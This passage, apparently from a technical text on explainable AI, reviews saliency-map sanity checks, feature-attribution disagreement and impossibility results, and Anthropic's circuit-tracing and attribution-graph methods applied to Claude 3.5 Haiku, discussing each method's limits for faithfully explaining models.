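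Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues used this idea to design two tests for image heatmaps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the **weight randomisation test**, they reset the layers of a trained network to random values, one after another from output to input, and compared each new heatmap with the original. In the **label randomisation test**, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised its training images and can only guess on new ones. They compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

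Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. On photographs, its heatmaps stayed the same even after Adebayo and colleagues reset every layer. On handwritten digits with random labels, its heatmaps changed visibly but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the heatmaps of GradCAM and guided backpropagation, also failed.

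Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues had reset many layers, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled. The rank correlation with the original heatmap fell to zero almost at once when they took signs into account, but not when they ignored them. The outline survives because the method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, the black pixels around a digit get an attribution of zero whatever the weights are, so even an untrained network produces a heatmap in the shape of the digit.

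The heatmaps that failed also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Adebayo and colleagues found a likely reason in a one-layer network that slides a small filter across the picture. The gradient at each pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and that pattern changes at edges but not in uniform areas, so outlines appear in the heatmap even when the filter is random.

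The outcome of these tests depends partly on how the tester compares heatmaps. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that some similarity measures showed a clear difference between heatmaps that looked nearly identical to people. This difficulty persists in recent uses of the weight test. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), resetting the final layer of an image network lowered the rank correlation more steeply than the Pearson correlation, which compares attribution values rather than their order.

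Passing is also weak evidence of fidelity. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the check as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. For example, a program that highlighted random pixels, using the weights only to seed its random-number generator, would pass both tests.

A faithful explanation method can fail the label test when the images are very simple. Every digit image has the same black background, so a network that memorises random labels still has to use the strokes of the digit. A heatmap that marks the strokes may therefore be right about both this network and one trained on the true labels. This weakens the label test on digits, but it doesn't explain why guided backpropagation's heatmaps of ordinary photographs didn't change with the weights.

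### Explanations of untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the concern to methods that examine a network's internal numbers. The title refers to a 2009 study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. If someone tests 1,000 unrelated signals at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will pass by chance.

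The paper reproduces the effect with BERT, a text network, after setting all its weights at random. The experimenters fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and tested whether its internal numbers correlated with whether each review was positive. Many correlations were significant at the 5% level, but the experimenters expect that correcting for the number of tests would remove these. They also trained a **probe**, a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's internal numbers, and it predicted the sentiment with some success.

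The probe probably succeeds because a random network still turns different words into different numbers, so the probe can learn that the numbers produced by "awful" go with bad reviews. The probe is extracting sentiment that was already in the text. A probe that finds sentiment in a trained network is therefore poor evidence that the network computes or uses sentiment. Similarly, Heap and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features, and found apparently interpretable features in language networks with random weights.

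*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher first chooses a distribution $\mu$ of questions about the network, a set $\mathcal{E}$ of permitted explanations and a measure of error $D$. The quality of an explanation $e$ is then its average error,

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

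where $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's true answer to question $q$ and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation implies. The task is **identifiable** if only one permitted explanation has the lowest error.

LIME's two-feature explanation of the loan model fits this description. The questions are the eight scores, the permitted explanations are linear formulas with two features, and the error is the squared difference. The same two formulas as before tie for the lowest error, so the task isn't identifiable. More data can't break the tie, because the eight rows already include every possible applicant. Under the proposal's recommendation for such cases, the lender would have to report both formulas, not only the one that leaves out the postcode.

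The second part of the proposal is to test each finding against alternatives by applying the same method to the trained network and to several randomised copies. If the finding is stronger in the trained network than in all $B$ copies, the p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is just below 0.05 for 20 copies. In the paper's test on probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. The tester can also reset only one block of layers or use a partially trained copy, which is a harder comparison for a claim about what the network learned late in training.

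Doing better than a random network is a weak requirement, as the paper itself says. Its framework also lets researchers choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, as long as they report the choice so that readers can treat it as an assumption.

### When methods disagree

Methods that respond to the model's weights can still give different explanations of the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. 22 of them almost always applied several methods to one prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They usually looked at the top five to ten features. Most counted two explanations as disagreeing if the top features, their order or their signs differed, but not if only the numerical values differed.

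Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement between six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. Their simplest measure is the share of top features that two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$ have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists.

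For a classifier of news sentences, the comparison covered each explanation method's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Even plain gradients and gradients multiplied by the input, which agreed better than most pairs, shared only 61% of their top words.

The methods shared more top features on records of criminal defendants, but these records have only seven features and Krishna and colleagues compared the top five. Any two top-five lists must therefore share at least three features, and two random lists would share 71% of their features on average. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP shared 95% of their top image regions, while the correlation between integrated gradients' and SmoothGrad's rankings of individual pixels was 0.001.

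Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong, as the loan applicant's Shapley values did when computed with different baselines. Agreement isn't strong evidence that explanations are right, either. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad agreed consistently on the tabular data, but SmoothGrad averages gradients, so it adds little independent support.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations of one network's predictions about defendants. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time and gradients multiplied by the input 7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how new it was. For another third, participants said that one explanation matched their intuition better, which means they chose it for its plausibility.

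Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of practitioners (12 of 14) used arbitrary rules or didn't know how to resolve disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as picking a favourite method; five had no way to decide; and the other two used some other measure, such as fidelity. The result is plausible, but the sample is too small to estimate how common these responses are among practitioners.

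*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training the model so that different methods give similar explanations. This might help if the training makes the model simpler. But a developer who has trained for agreement can no longer use that agreement as independent evidence that the explanations are right.

### Why no method is best everywhere

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) offer a reason for much of the disagreement. They prove that eight common methods, including the six that Krishna and colleagues compared, fit a linear model to the complex model. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood where they fit the linear model and in how they measure error. Guided backpropagation and GradCAM don't work this way.

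The framework leads to a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of permitted explanations, such as linear formulas, and let $\ell(f,g,x)$ be the error of explanation $g$ for model $f$ at input $x$. In simplified notation, the distance between the model and the explanations is

$$d(f,\mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x} \ell(f,g,x)$$

The quantity $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ is the largest error of the best permitted explanation. By the theorem, however accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$. This is because every permitted explanation has an error of at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ at some input, so its largest error is at least that large in any neighbourhood that includes that input.

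If error is measured as the absolute difference in score, the distance between linear formulas and the loan model is 0.1, and the three-feature fit reaches this limit. The gradient formula for applicant (1,1,1) has no error in her immediate neighbourhood but is wrong by 0.4 for applicant (0,0,0).

That error doesn't matter to the applicant (1,1,1) if she only wants to know what would happen after a single change. The theorem guarantees that a bad neighbourhood exists, but not that it is relevant to the person using the explanation. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile without specifying a neighbourhood. They also recommend checking that the method can recover the model exactly when the model is simple enough to be one of the permitted explanations, since the distance is then zero.

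### The impossibility theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem leaves open whether a method is reliable close to the input it explains. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which PNAS published in 2024, proved that SHAP and integrated gradients can fail even there. Their theorem covers every method with two properties. A method is **complete** if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline:

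$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X)$$

where $\mu$ is now the distribution of baseline inputs. A method is **linear** if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

The theorem also requires the feature to vary continuously around the input, and the baseline to include values outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about. The class of possible models must include models that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. The loan table doesn't meet the continuity condition because its features are only 0 or 1.

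A variant in which income ranges from 0 to 1 and is the only feature shows why the theorem holds. Two lenders give these scores, with straight lines between the points:

| Income | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.2 |

An applicant with an income of 0.5 scores 0.3 at both lenders. With zero income as the baseline, any complete method gives her income an attribution of $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$ at both. But earning slightly more would raise her score at lender A and lower it at lender B. The attribution misses this difference because it depends only on the scores at 0.5 and at zero income, which don't determine the slope at 0.5.

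The general proof works the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues fix how the model behaves near the input, then tilt the lines farther away to give the attribution any value they want. They can therefore build two models with the same attribution for the feature, one that rises near the input and one that falls there. No rule that uses only this attribution can distinguish them.

They express the result in terms of a test. Suppose a user wants to detect models whose score falls as income rises. The test's sensitivity is its lowest chance of detecting the fall in any such model, and its specificity is its lowest chance of correctly reporting no fall in any model whose score rises. Random guessing can make the two add up to 1. The theorem states that no test that relies on a complete and linear attribution can do better:

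$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The loan model shows that this inference can be wrong. With the baseline (0,1,0), the payment record has a Shapley value of zero for the applicant (1,1,1), but she would lose the loan without it.

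The theorem covers the worst case, and trained networks might behave better than the examples in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether attributions showed which way to change a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images. The image tests changed one pixel at a time by up to 10% of its range, so they are weak evidence about whether a heatmap can identify an important region.

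The theorem doesn't show that these attributions are false. In the example, the applicant's score is 0.2 higher than the score at zero income, and a complete method should report that difference. But the applicant can't use it to decide whether to earn more. For a small enough change in income, the applicant can use the gradient, which is 0.4 at lender A and −1 at lender B, so earning slightly more would raise the score at A and lower it at B.

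A developer can also run the model on the changed input. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a developer can answer this kind of question reliably with enough runs if the output can't change too fast as the input changes. In one example with ten features, they need about 20,000 runs to detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time. An applicant who wants to know the effect of one specific change needs only one run.

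Later papers find further limits when features are correlated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no complete ranking of such features can be both faithful and stable. If two features carry nearly the same information, equally good models can rely on different ones, so a faithful ranking has to differ between the models. This is a problem for someone who wants one ranking to cover every retrained version of a model, but not a fault in the explanation of a particular version.

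### What a user must know about the model first

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, worked out what a user has to know about a model before an explanation adds anything substantial. They begin with the set $\mathcal{F}$ of models that the user thinks possible. Learning the prediction for an input $x_0$ narrows this set to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, the models that give the same prediction. Learning the explanation narrows it again to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, the models that also have the same explanation. They define the explanation as **informative** if

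$$\text{Rad}(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < \text{Rad}(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

Here Rad is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in a set can fit random labels. An explanation may rule out many models and still fail this test if the remaining models fit random labels just as well as before.

Günther and colleagues prove that common explanations of tabular models are uninformative under weak assumptions and informative under stronger ones.

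| Explanation | Not informative if the user knows only that | Informative if the user also knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the model is differentiable (it has a slope everywhere) | its gradients and curvature are low |
| Counterfactual (a changed input) | the model is differentiable | its output can change only at a limited rate |
| SHAP or anchor | the model is a decision tree | the tree is shallow |

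For example, suppose the gradient of an applicant's score with respect to income is 0.4. If she knows only that the model is differentiable, she can't rule out that the score starts falling just above her income. If the lender also guarantees that the gradient changes by at most 0.2 per unit of income, she can work out that raising her income by 0.5 would add between 0.175 and 0.225 to her score.

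A similar guarantee would solve the earlier problem of the two lenders whose models give the applicant (1,1,1) identical Shapley values. If the second lender discloses that its model has no interactions, the applicant can add the values to the baseline score of 0.1 to calculate any applicant's score. The first lender can't truthfully say this about its model, so its customers can't safely use the values in this way.

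The developer can instead guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Both kinds of guarantee require establishing a property of the model, which is hard for a large network unless the developer designed it to have that property. Günther and colleagues consider current post-hoc explanations unsuitable for the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act unless developers add this kind of information.

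Their definition is demanding because it concerns knowledge of the whole model. If we assume little about the model, knowing the exact effect of one applicant's postcode does little to narrow down how the model treats everyone else, but it may be all she needs to decide whether to move.

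## Explaining a language model through a simplified copy of its computation

Feature attributions and surrogate models describe how a model's output depends on its input, but not the steps in between. A developer may need those steps to find out whether a language model worked out an answer or memorised it, since both would produce the same words. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to trace these steps. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, build a more readable copy of a language model and draw a diagram of how the copy produces one word of output. A companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024.

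A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates the list layer by layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each token with units called neurons. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a diagram of neurons would be hard to read. In their copy of the model, Ameisen and colleagues replace the neurons with a much larger set of artificial units called features. A feature might become active on text about Texas, for example. In earlier sections, "feature" meant part of the input, such as a word or an applicant's income.

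### Training the copy

A **transcoder** is a network that receives the same input as an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's output using only a few active features at a time. Ameisen and colleagues use a **cross-layer transcoder**, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the input at layer $\ell$, the features' activations are

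$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\big)$$

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The copy's prediction of the MLP output $y^\ell$ adds up the contributions from this layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$ to minimise the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss measures how far the predictions are from the original outputs, and the sparsity loss penalises active features:

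$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\big(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\big)$$

Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty roughly counts the active features. The setting $c$ controls how soon the penalty levels off. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer active features to read but makes the predictions less accurate, much as a smaller $K$ does in LIME.

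The largest copy of an 18-layer research model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token, and an error of 21.7%. The copies therefore miss part of each layer's output, even before researchers use them to draw a diagram. Training a copy also takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 3,800 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, for a model with 9 billion weights.

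### Running the copy in place of the model

The **replacement model** is the original language model with the transcoder's predictions in place of its MLP outputs and its attention layers unchanged. For the 18-layer model, the replacement and the original had the same most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. This measure is Craven and Shavlik's percentage agreement, applied to next tokens instead of diagnoses.

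On half of the test prompts, the copy gives a different answer from the model it is supposed to explain. Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, because very predictable tokens would have made the test too easy. The copy could therefore match the model more often on ordinary text. Matching it half the time is also much better than random guessing, since the model chooses among thousands of possible tokens.

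Errors grow as the copy runs. The transcoder learned from inputs from the original model, but in the replacement model its later layers receive the output of its own imperfect earlier layers. A small error in layer 3 gives layer 4 a slightly unfamiliar input, which can make layer 4's error larger.

### Correcting the copy for one prompt

To explain a single answer, Ameisen and colleagues build a **local replacement model**. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's prediction, and add that difference back as a fixed number. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, who adapted the method to image generators, list the three substitutions involved:

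1. The MLP layers become transcoders plus the recorded errors.
2. The attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from every other token, stay fixed at their values for this prompt.
3. The scaling factors that keep the numbers in each layer within a normal range stay fixed too.

The substitutions don't change the output for this prompt, so the local replacement model always agrees with the original on it. This agreement is not evidence of fidelity, because the two would agree even if the transcoder always predicted zero. The recorded errors would then contain the whole output of every MLP layer. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and departs from it farther away. The loan applicant's Shapley values have a similar limitation.

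Freezing the attention patterns and scaling factors makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, so the researchers can divide up each feature's input exactly. Freezing them also removes any explanation of why the model attended to one token and not another.

### Drawing the attribution graph

An **attribution graph** shows how the local replacement model arrived at one output token. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the possible output tokens, and **error nodes**, which represent the recorded differences. The strength of the connection from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

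$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between the two in the local copy. The connections into a feature add up to its total input, before the threshold is applied. An error node has connections going out but none coming in, because nothing in the copy accounts for it.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the name of some capital. The Texas features and the capital-name features both promote "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the copy uses both a two-step inference and a shortcut. A list of important words in the prompt could not show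 the step through Texas, because "Texas" does not appear in the prompt.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph comes from readable features and how much from error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues first replace the connection strengths with their absolute values (or set negative ones to zero) and scale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting table of connections, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

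$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the table for which every node connects only to itself.

The **replacement score** is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens along paths containing no error nodes. The **completeness score** is the share of a node's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over all nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) notes that both scores measure how thoroughly the features account for the computation, but that testing whether individual connections are accurate requires experiments on the model.

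For example, if each node in a chain gets 80% of its input from the node before it and 20% from an error node, completeness is 0.8 however long the chain is. But the replacement score falls as the chain gets longer, to 0.64 after two steps and 0.33 after five, because the path loses a fifth of its influence at every step.

For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder's graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the completeness score was 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37. Path length probably explains most of the gap in replacement scores. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. As a rough check, raising each completeness score to the power of the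 corresponding path length gives about 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores.

Shorter paths are easier to read but may not be the ones the model uses. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a path of seven features that all represent Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues note that Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other across layers in the longer graph, and that the shorter graph doesn't show this. If the original model also works this way, the shorter graph is less faithful even though it scores better.

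The scores also depend on how many features are active. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four transcoder designs and reports that one had the second-best replacement score despite the worst reconstruction error, because it used 452 features per token while the top-scoring design used 360. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph of all the original neurons has a replacement score of 1, since it replaces nothing. With only 10 to 100 units allowed per token, one published family of transcoders did better than the original neurons and another did not. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on two small open models, but these are not directly comparable with Anthropic's figures for a different model. A useful comparison would hold the model, the prompts and the number of active features constant.

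### Pruning and grouping

A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and by default keep those that account for about 80% of it. They then keep the connections that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This usually leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the connections. They describe the thresholds as arbitrary and chosen by hand to make the graphs readable without losing important paths.

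The table shows the effect on one graph, for a prompt that the model completes with an acronym. The scores count every pruned node as an error node.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by 0.04. Pruning it from 55 to 27 removes far fewer nodes but lowers completeness by 0.12. Pruning removes the least influential nodes first, so each node removed lowers completeness more as the graph gets smaller.

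Even 55 nodes are too many for a simple diagram, so the researchers label the features and group related ones by hand into **supernodes**. In another acronym prompt, they combine three features that respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts, because only the initial D matters for the answer. Their differences might matter in a different prompt, and the grouped diagram would not show them.

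Labels can also be broader than the features they describe. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but found no feature that was active on all twelve, as one labelled "say 'during'" should be. They made numerous labelling mistakes even for arithmetic, where they could check each feature on every relevant input. Even a sensible label is weak evidence, since similar methods also find apparently interpretable features in networks with random weights.

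Ameisen and colleagues chose not to calculate scores for the final hand-drawn diagrams, which leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as those indicating that a prompt is a maths problem. A score such as 0.61 or 0.70 therefore applies to a larger graph than the diagram most readers will see, and nobody knows how much of the computation the diagram covers. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) partly addresses this problem with software that groups features by how they respond to a set of test prompts. Its versions of the two scores count only the grouped features as explained.

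### Testing the graph on the original model

A graph describes the copy rather than the original model, so Ameisen and colleagues treat the graph as a hypothesis about the original and test it by changing the original's internal activity. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features. The Texas features became less active, while the features that promote the name of a capital hardly changed, as expected from the graph. When they then suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that an intermediate step representing the state affects the answer, but it doesn't show how much of the original answer came from the shortcut.

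These experiments test the graph less strictly than they appear to. The researchers usually change whole groups of features, check only the direction of the effect, and use whichever layer gives the largest one. They often have to push a feature to a negative multiple of its original value, because setting it to zero changes too little. Direct effects between features are nearly certain to match the graph, because the experiment keeps the attention patterns fixed and changes the activity along the same directions the graph uses. If the graph shows A activating B and B activating C, suppressing A will reduce B almost automatically, so only the effect on C, or on the model's answer, is a real test. Lindsey and colleagues consider the effect on the answer the most important evidence, and they fix their labels and groups before they measure it.

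Controls make such an experiment more convincing. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* uses random sets of features from outside the labelled groups as controls, matching the number of features in each layer. Mazur and colleagues had people judge pairs of images without knowing which image came from an altered run of the generator. With the same number of features altered, those chosen from the graph corrected a habitual colour more often than the single target feature did. They also destroyed the object in the picture less often than features chosen only because they were active at the same time.

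Ameisen and colleagues also tested their graphs on 20 prompts by removing every feature in turn and measuring how much the activity of later features changed. The rank correlation between the influence shown in the graphs and the measured change was 0.72. The graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which features affect which others, but a rank correlation doesn't test whether they get the size of the effects right. Some of the agreement may also come from the nearly automatic direct effects.

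A stricter test is to make the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compare the effects on later layers. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between the two results was about 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. Both measures got much worse over the following layers, which is a serious problem for a method that explains answers as chains of steps.

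Larger copies reconstructed the model's activity more accurately, but their responses to a change were slightly less faithful in direction and much less faithful in size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen scaling factors cause much of the error in size. The result suggests that a copy trained to reproduce a model's activity doesn't necessarily respond to changes as the model does. But to explain the computation, a copy must use the same mechanisms as the original, which Ameisen and colleagues call **mechanistic faithfulness**. They conclude that their descriptions may be accurate only "at a very coarse level".

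### What the graphs leave out

Freezing attention can leave out how a model chose its answer. For example, one multiple-choice prompt asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers B. In the graph, this answer comes mainly from a feature that is active on the tokens following "(B)". The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the model chooses an answer here by attending to the right option, and the local copy takes the attention pattern as given.

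This omission doesn't lower the replacement and completeness scores, because frozen attention creates no error nodes. A graph could therefore score highly and still leave out the step the user asked about. Ameisen and colleagues report many prompts on which this limitation makes their graphs essentially useless.

Other omissions do appear as error nodes. In one example, a user scrambles the spelling and capitals of a request for malware, and the model refuses it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. Developers investigating strange behaviour may often run into this problem, since the copy is likely to be least accurate on unusual prompts.

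The graphs also show only active features, but a model may give an answer because some feature stayed inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer a question, and features for well-known people suppress them. To find this mechanism, the researchers compared prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name. The graph for Michael Jordan alone would not have shown the suppressed features. A researcher has to choose a comparison prompt to find them, just as the user of a feature attribution has to choose a baseline.

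Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify. They add that their published examples are the successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate measures how often the researchers were satisfied, not how faithful the graphs were, so a satisfying graph still needs testing. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that finding nothing wrong in a model with these methods would be only slight evidence that it is safe, because there is a significant chance of missing the problem.

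### Adding attention to the graphs

In July 2025 the Anthropic team published a way to explain attention patterns. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that decides how much one token attends to another. An attention layer has several heads, each with its own table of weights $W_{QK}$. If $x_q$ is the list of numbers at the token that receives information and $x_k$ is the list at the token that might supply it, the score is $x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$. Each list is approximately a sum of features with directions $u$, so the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

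$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, u_i^\top W_{QK}\, u_j + r$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations at the two tokens, and $r$ contains the terms involving fixed offsets or reconstruction errors. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph, so they know which attention scores to look at.

When they applied this to the multiple-choice question, they found features at option B that mark it as the correct answer, and heads that attend to such features, especially when the prompt calls for a multiple-choice answer. They tested the mechanism by suppressing these features at B and adding them at A or C. The new graph explains how the model selects B once it has marked 1945 as correct, but it doesn't fully explain how the model marks 1945 as correct, because error nodes hide the information that comes from other tokens.

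The method can also cast doubt on a plausible guess about how a model works. When asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers yes. Kamath and colleagues found that some heads respond when the object and the colour fit together and others when they don't. When they replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads, the answer changed from yes to no. They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

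Following attention through transcoders is difficult because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues therefore use sparse autoencoders, which break down the activity at each layer without imitating the MLP that produces it. This makes connections through MLP layers nonlinear, so the attributions may be harder to interpret or may hold only for the prompt being studied. The extension also explains attention scores one pair of tokens at a time, although the attention pattern depends on competition among all of them. Researchers still have to find important inhibitory effects by hand.

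### Taking the parts from the model's own weights

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) raises the more basic objection that a transcoder computes its output with a different kind of function from the network it imitates. This makes it hard to relate the transcoder's explanation to the weights that produce the network's output, or to predict from that explanation how the network will behave on a different kind of text. The paper argues that explaining an attribution graph is not the same as explaining the network's computation. The stored list of loan scores has the same problem, because it matches the results of the lender's formula without using the formula.

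Their alternative, adversarial parameter decomposition, splits the weights themselves into simple parts. It writes each table of weights $W$ approximately as a sum,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

in which each part $u_c v_c^\top$ responds to one direction in the input and writes to one direction in the output. A correction term makes up any difference from the original weights. Training looks for parts of which only a few are needed on any one input. It also requires that removing any combination of the other parts leaves the output nearly unchanged, and it searches for the most damaging combinations.

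The loan formula, $0.1 + 0.2a + 0.1b + 0.4bc$, shows why a test should remove the unneeded parts in every combination. The formula's four terms are its natural parts. For the applicant (1,1,0), who has an unfavoured postcode, the last term is zero and can be removed. A misleading decomposition could add two more parts, +0.3 and −0.3. Removing both leaves the applicant's score at 0.4, so a test that only removed all the unneeded parts together would miss the problem. Removing just one changes the score to 0.1 or 0.7, which shows that the two parts are artefacts of the decomposition.

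Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They report that it achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active parts than transcoders did, and split single concepts among several parts less often. The method also decomposes attention layers, including computations spread over several heads. Guided by their understanding of the parts, they edited the model's weights by hand and changed one of its behaviours in a predictable way. This is stronger and more independent evidence for the method than resistance to removing parts, because the method's training rewards that resistance.

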